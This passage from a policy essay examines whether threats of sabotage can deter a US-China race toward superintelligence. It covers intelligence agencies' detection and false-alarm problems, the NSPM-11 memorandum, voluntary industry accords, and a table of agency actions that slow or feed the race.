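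Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, says nuclear deterrence depends on states having a clear red line, seeing an attack, knowing who launched it and being able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires neither retaliation nor knowing who carried out the sabotage. They are right about both, but a state still has to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it.

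Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can aim their threats at the riskiest method, what they call intelligence recursion, where AI systems design their successors without people. A rival could then continue with safer methods. But this works only if an agency can tell the methods apart, and a data centre doing automated research may look much like one serving customers from the outside.

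Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest account of this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. He cites DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Research may be spread over many laboratories and may speed up suddenly. An agency might also mistake preparations for an ordinary cloud service for a rush to build superintelligence.

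False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that in 5 of 100 similar situations a rival is about to start a dangerous project. An agency that detects 90 percent of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others would give about 4.5 correct warnings and 9.5 false ones. About two-thirds of the attacks based on its warnings would hit a rival that was not about to start such a project. These numbers are invented, but trying to detect rare events generally causes this problem.

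The main disagreement is over how much time agencies would have. Hendrycks and Khoja report that David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), thinks the final stage could take only days or weeks, whereas they say most projections give it months to years. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents the argument that China would probably notice rapid American progress in time. It also presents the counterargument that China might follow the work accurately but fail to foresee its consequences. Failing to foresee the consequences seems at least as likely as failing to notice the progress, since governments would be judging a technology that has never existed.

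Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and that talks, inspections and agreed warnings would reduce them. This is the strongest part of their case, but those measures would help without any threat of sabotage, and the threat adds new risks. An intruder who can watch a project can often also copy or damage it, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends. Sabotage may also make a rival more hostile. In the race model, if the leader's sabotage increased its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the risk would still be 50 percent.

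Defences against theft make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very hard to hack, states could carry out the threat of sabotage only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like an escalation. But a company can't block Chinese theft while leaving its network open to Chinese sabotage. Weak security also lets in criminals and smaller states, so leaving projects vulnerable to preserve deterrence would be a mistake.

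Two alternatives from RAND rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) argues that the United States should become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough, or an attack on its AI industry, would do less harm. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience reduces the advantage of winning, which lowers enmity and increases safety in the race model. It also doesn't require an agency to guess correctly what is happening inside a foreign laboratory.

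### The race in 2026

Section 4(e) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 orders intelligence agencies to prioritise collection on foreign AI that threatens American security, the economy or "strategic competitiveness". This collection covers chips, models, uses and government policies. The State Department must also plan how to share the findings with allies. The published text does not mention using the findings to verify compliance with an agreement with China.

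Good estimates of China's progress would be valuable because current estimates of the American lead range from about 90 days to about six months. The race model has no units of time, but if six months corresponded to a lead of 0.3, 90 days would correspond to about 0.15. The risk would then be 50 percent with a six-month lead and 75 percent with a 90-day lead. If the government wrongly believed the shorter estimate, it might pressure developers to cut safety work for no reason.

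The memorandum also promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, which is unlikely to reassure China. Fudan University's analysis predicts that faster military and intelligence use of AI by one country will push others to catch up. It adds that governments lack established channels for reporting military AI accidents to one another. The analysis is useful evidence of how Chinese experts interpret the memorandum, although a Chinese university has its own reasons to criticise American policy.

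American officials also worry about Chinese theft. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who wrote that Beijing is racing to "build and acquire" AI with hacking abilities like those of Mythos. Fear of theft was reportedly one reason for the pause in cryptographic research. The pause could protect the American lead from theft, but it could also reduce that lead.

There has been little progress toward formal limits on AI. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which does not suggest a commitment to slow down. Trump also refused calls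 to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Without an agreement, American and Chinese agencies have no shared limit to verify, and each side will probably see the other's spying as an attempt to win.

### Which actions slow a race, and which feed it?

| Agency's action | Usual effect | What could reverse it |
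|---|---|---|
| Correcting an exaggerated estimate of a rival | Slows the race | The new estimate shows that the two sides are nearly level |
| Stealing from the leader | Feeds the race | The leader never finds out |
| Protecting the leader's models | Slows the race | A very hostile laggard gives up on catching up safely |
| Checking an agreement | Slows the race | The agency uses its access to steal |
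| Threatening or carrying out sabotage | Probably feeds the race | Both sides can recognise a dangerous project early and agree on what counts as one |

An agency can do several of these things at once, and might use the same break-in for both warning and theft. The United States could partly separate the two by forbidding its agencies to pass stolen model designs to any developer, including one working for the government. China would have little reason to trust this rule at first. The rule would still help American officials, because an agency that doesn't benefit from a rival's secrets has one less reason to exaggerate the threat.

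American agencies could also publish regular estimates of foreign AI progress, including dissenting views and how confident the analysts are. They could leave out sources and methods, as they already do in public threat assessments. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, but most voters heard only that the Soviet Union was ahead.
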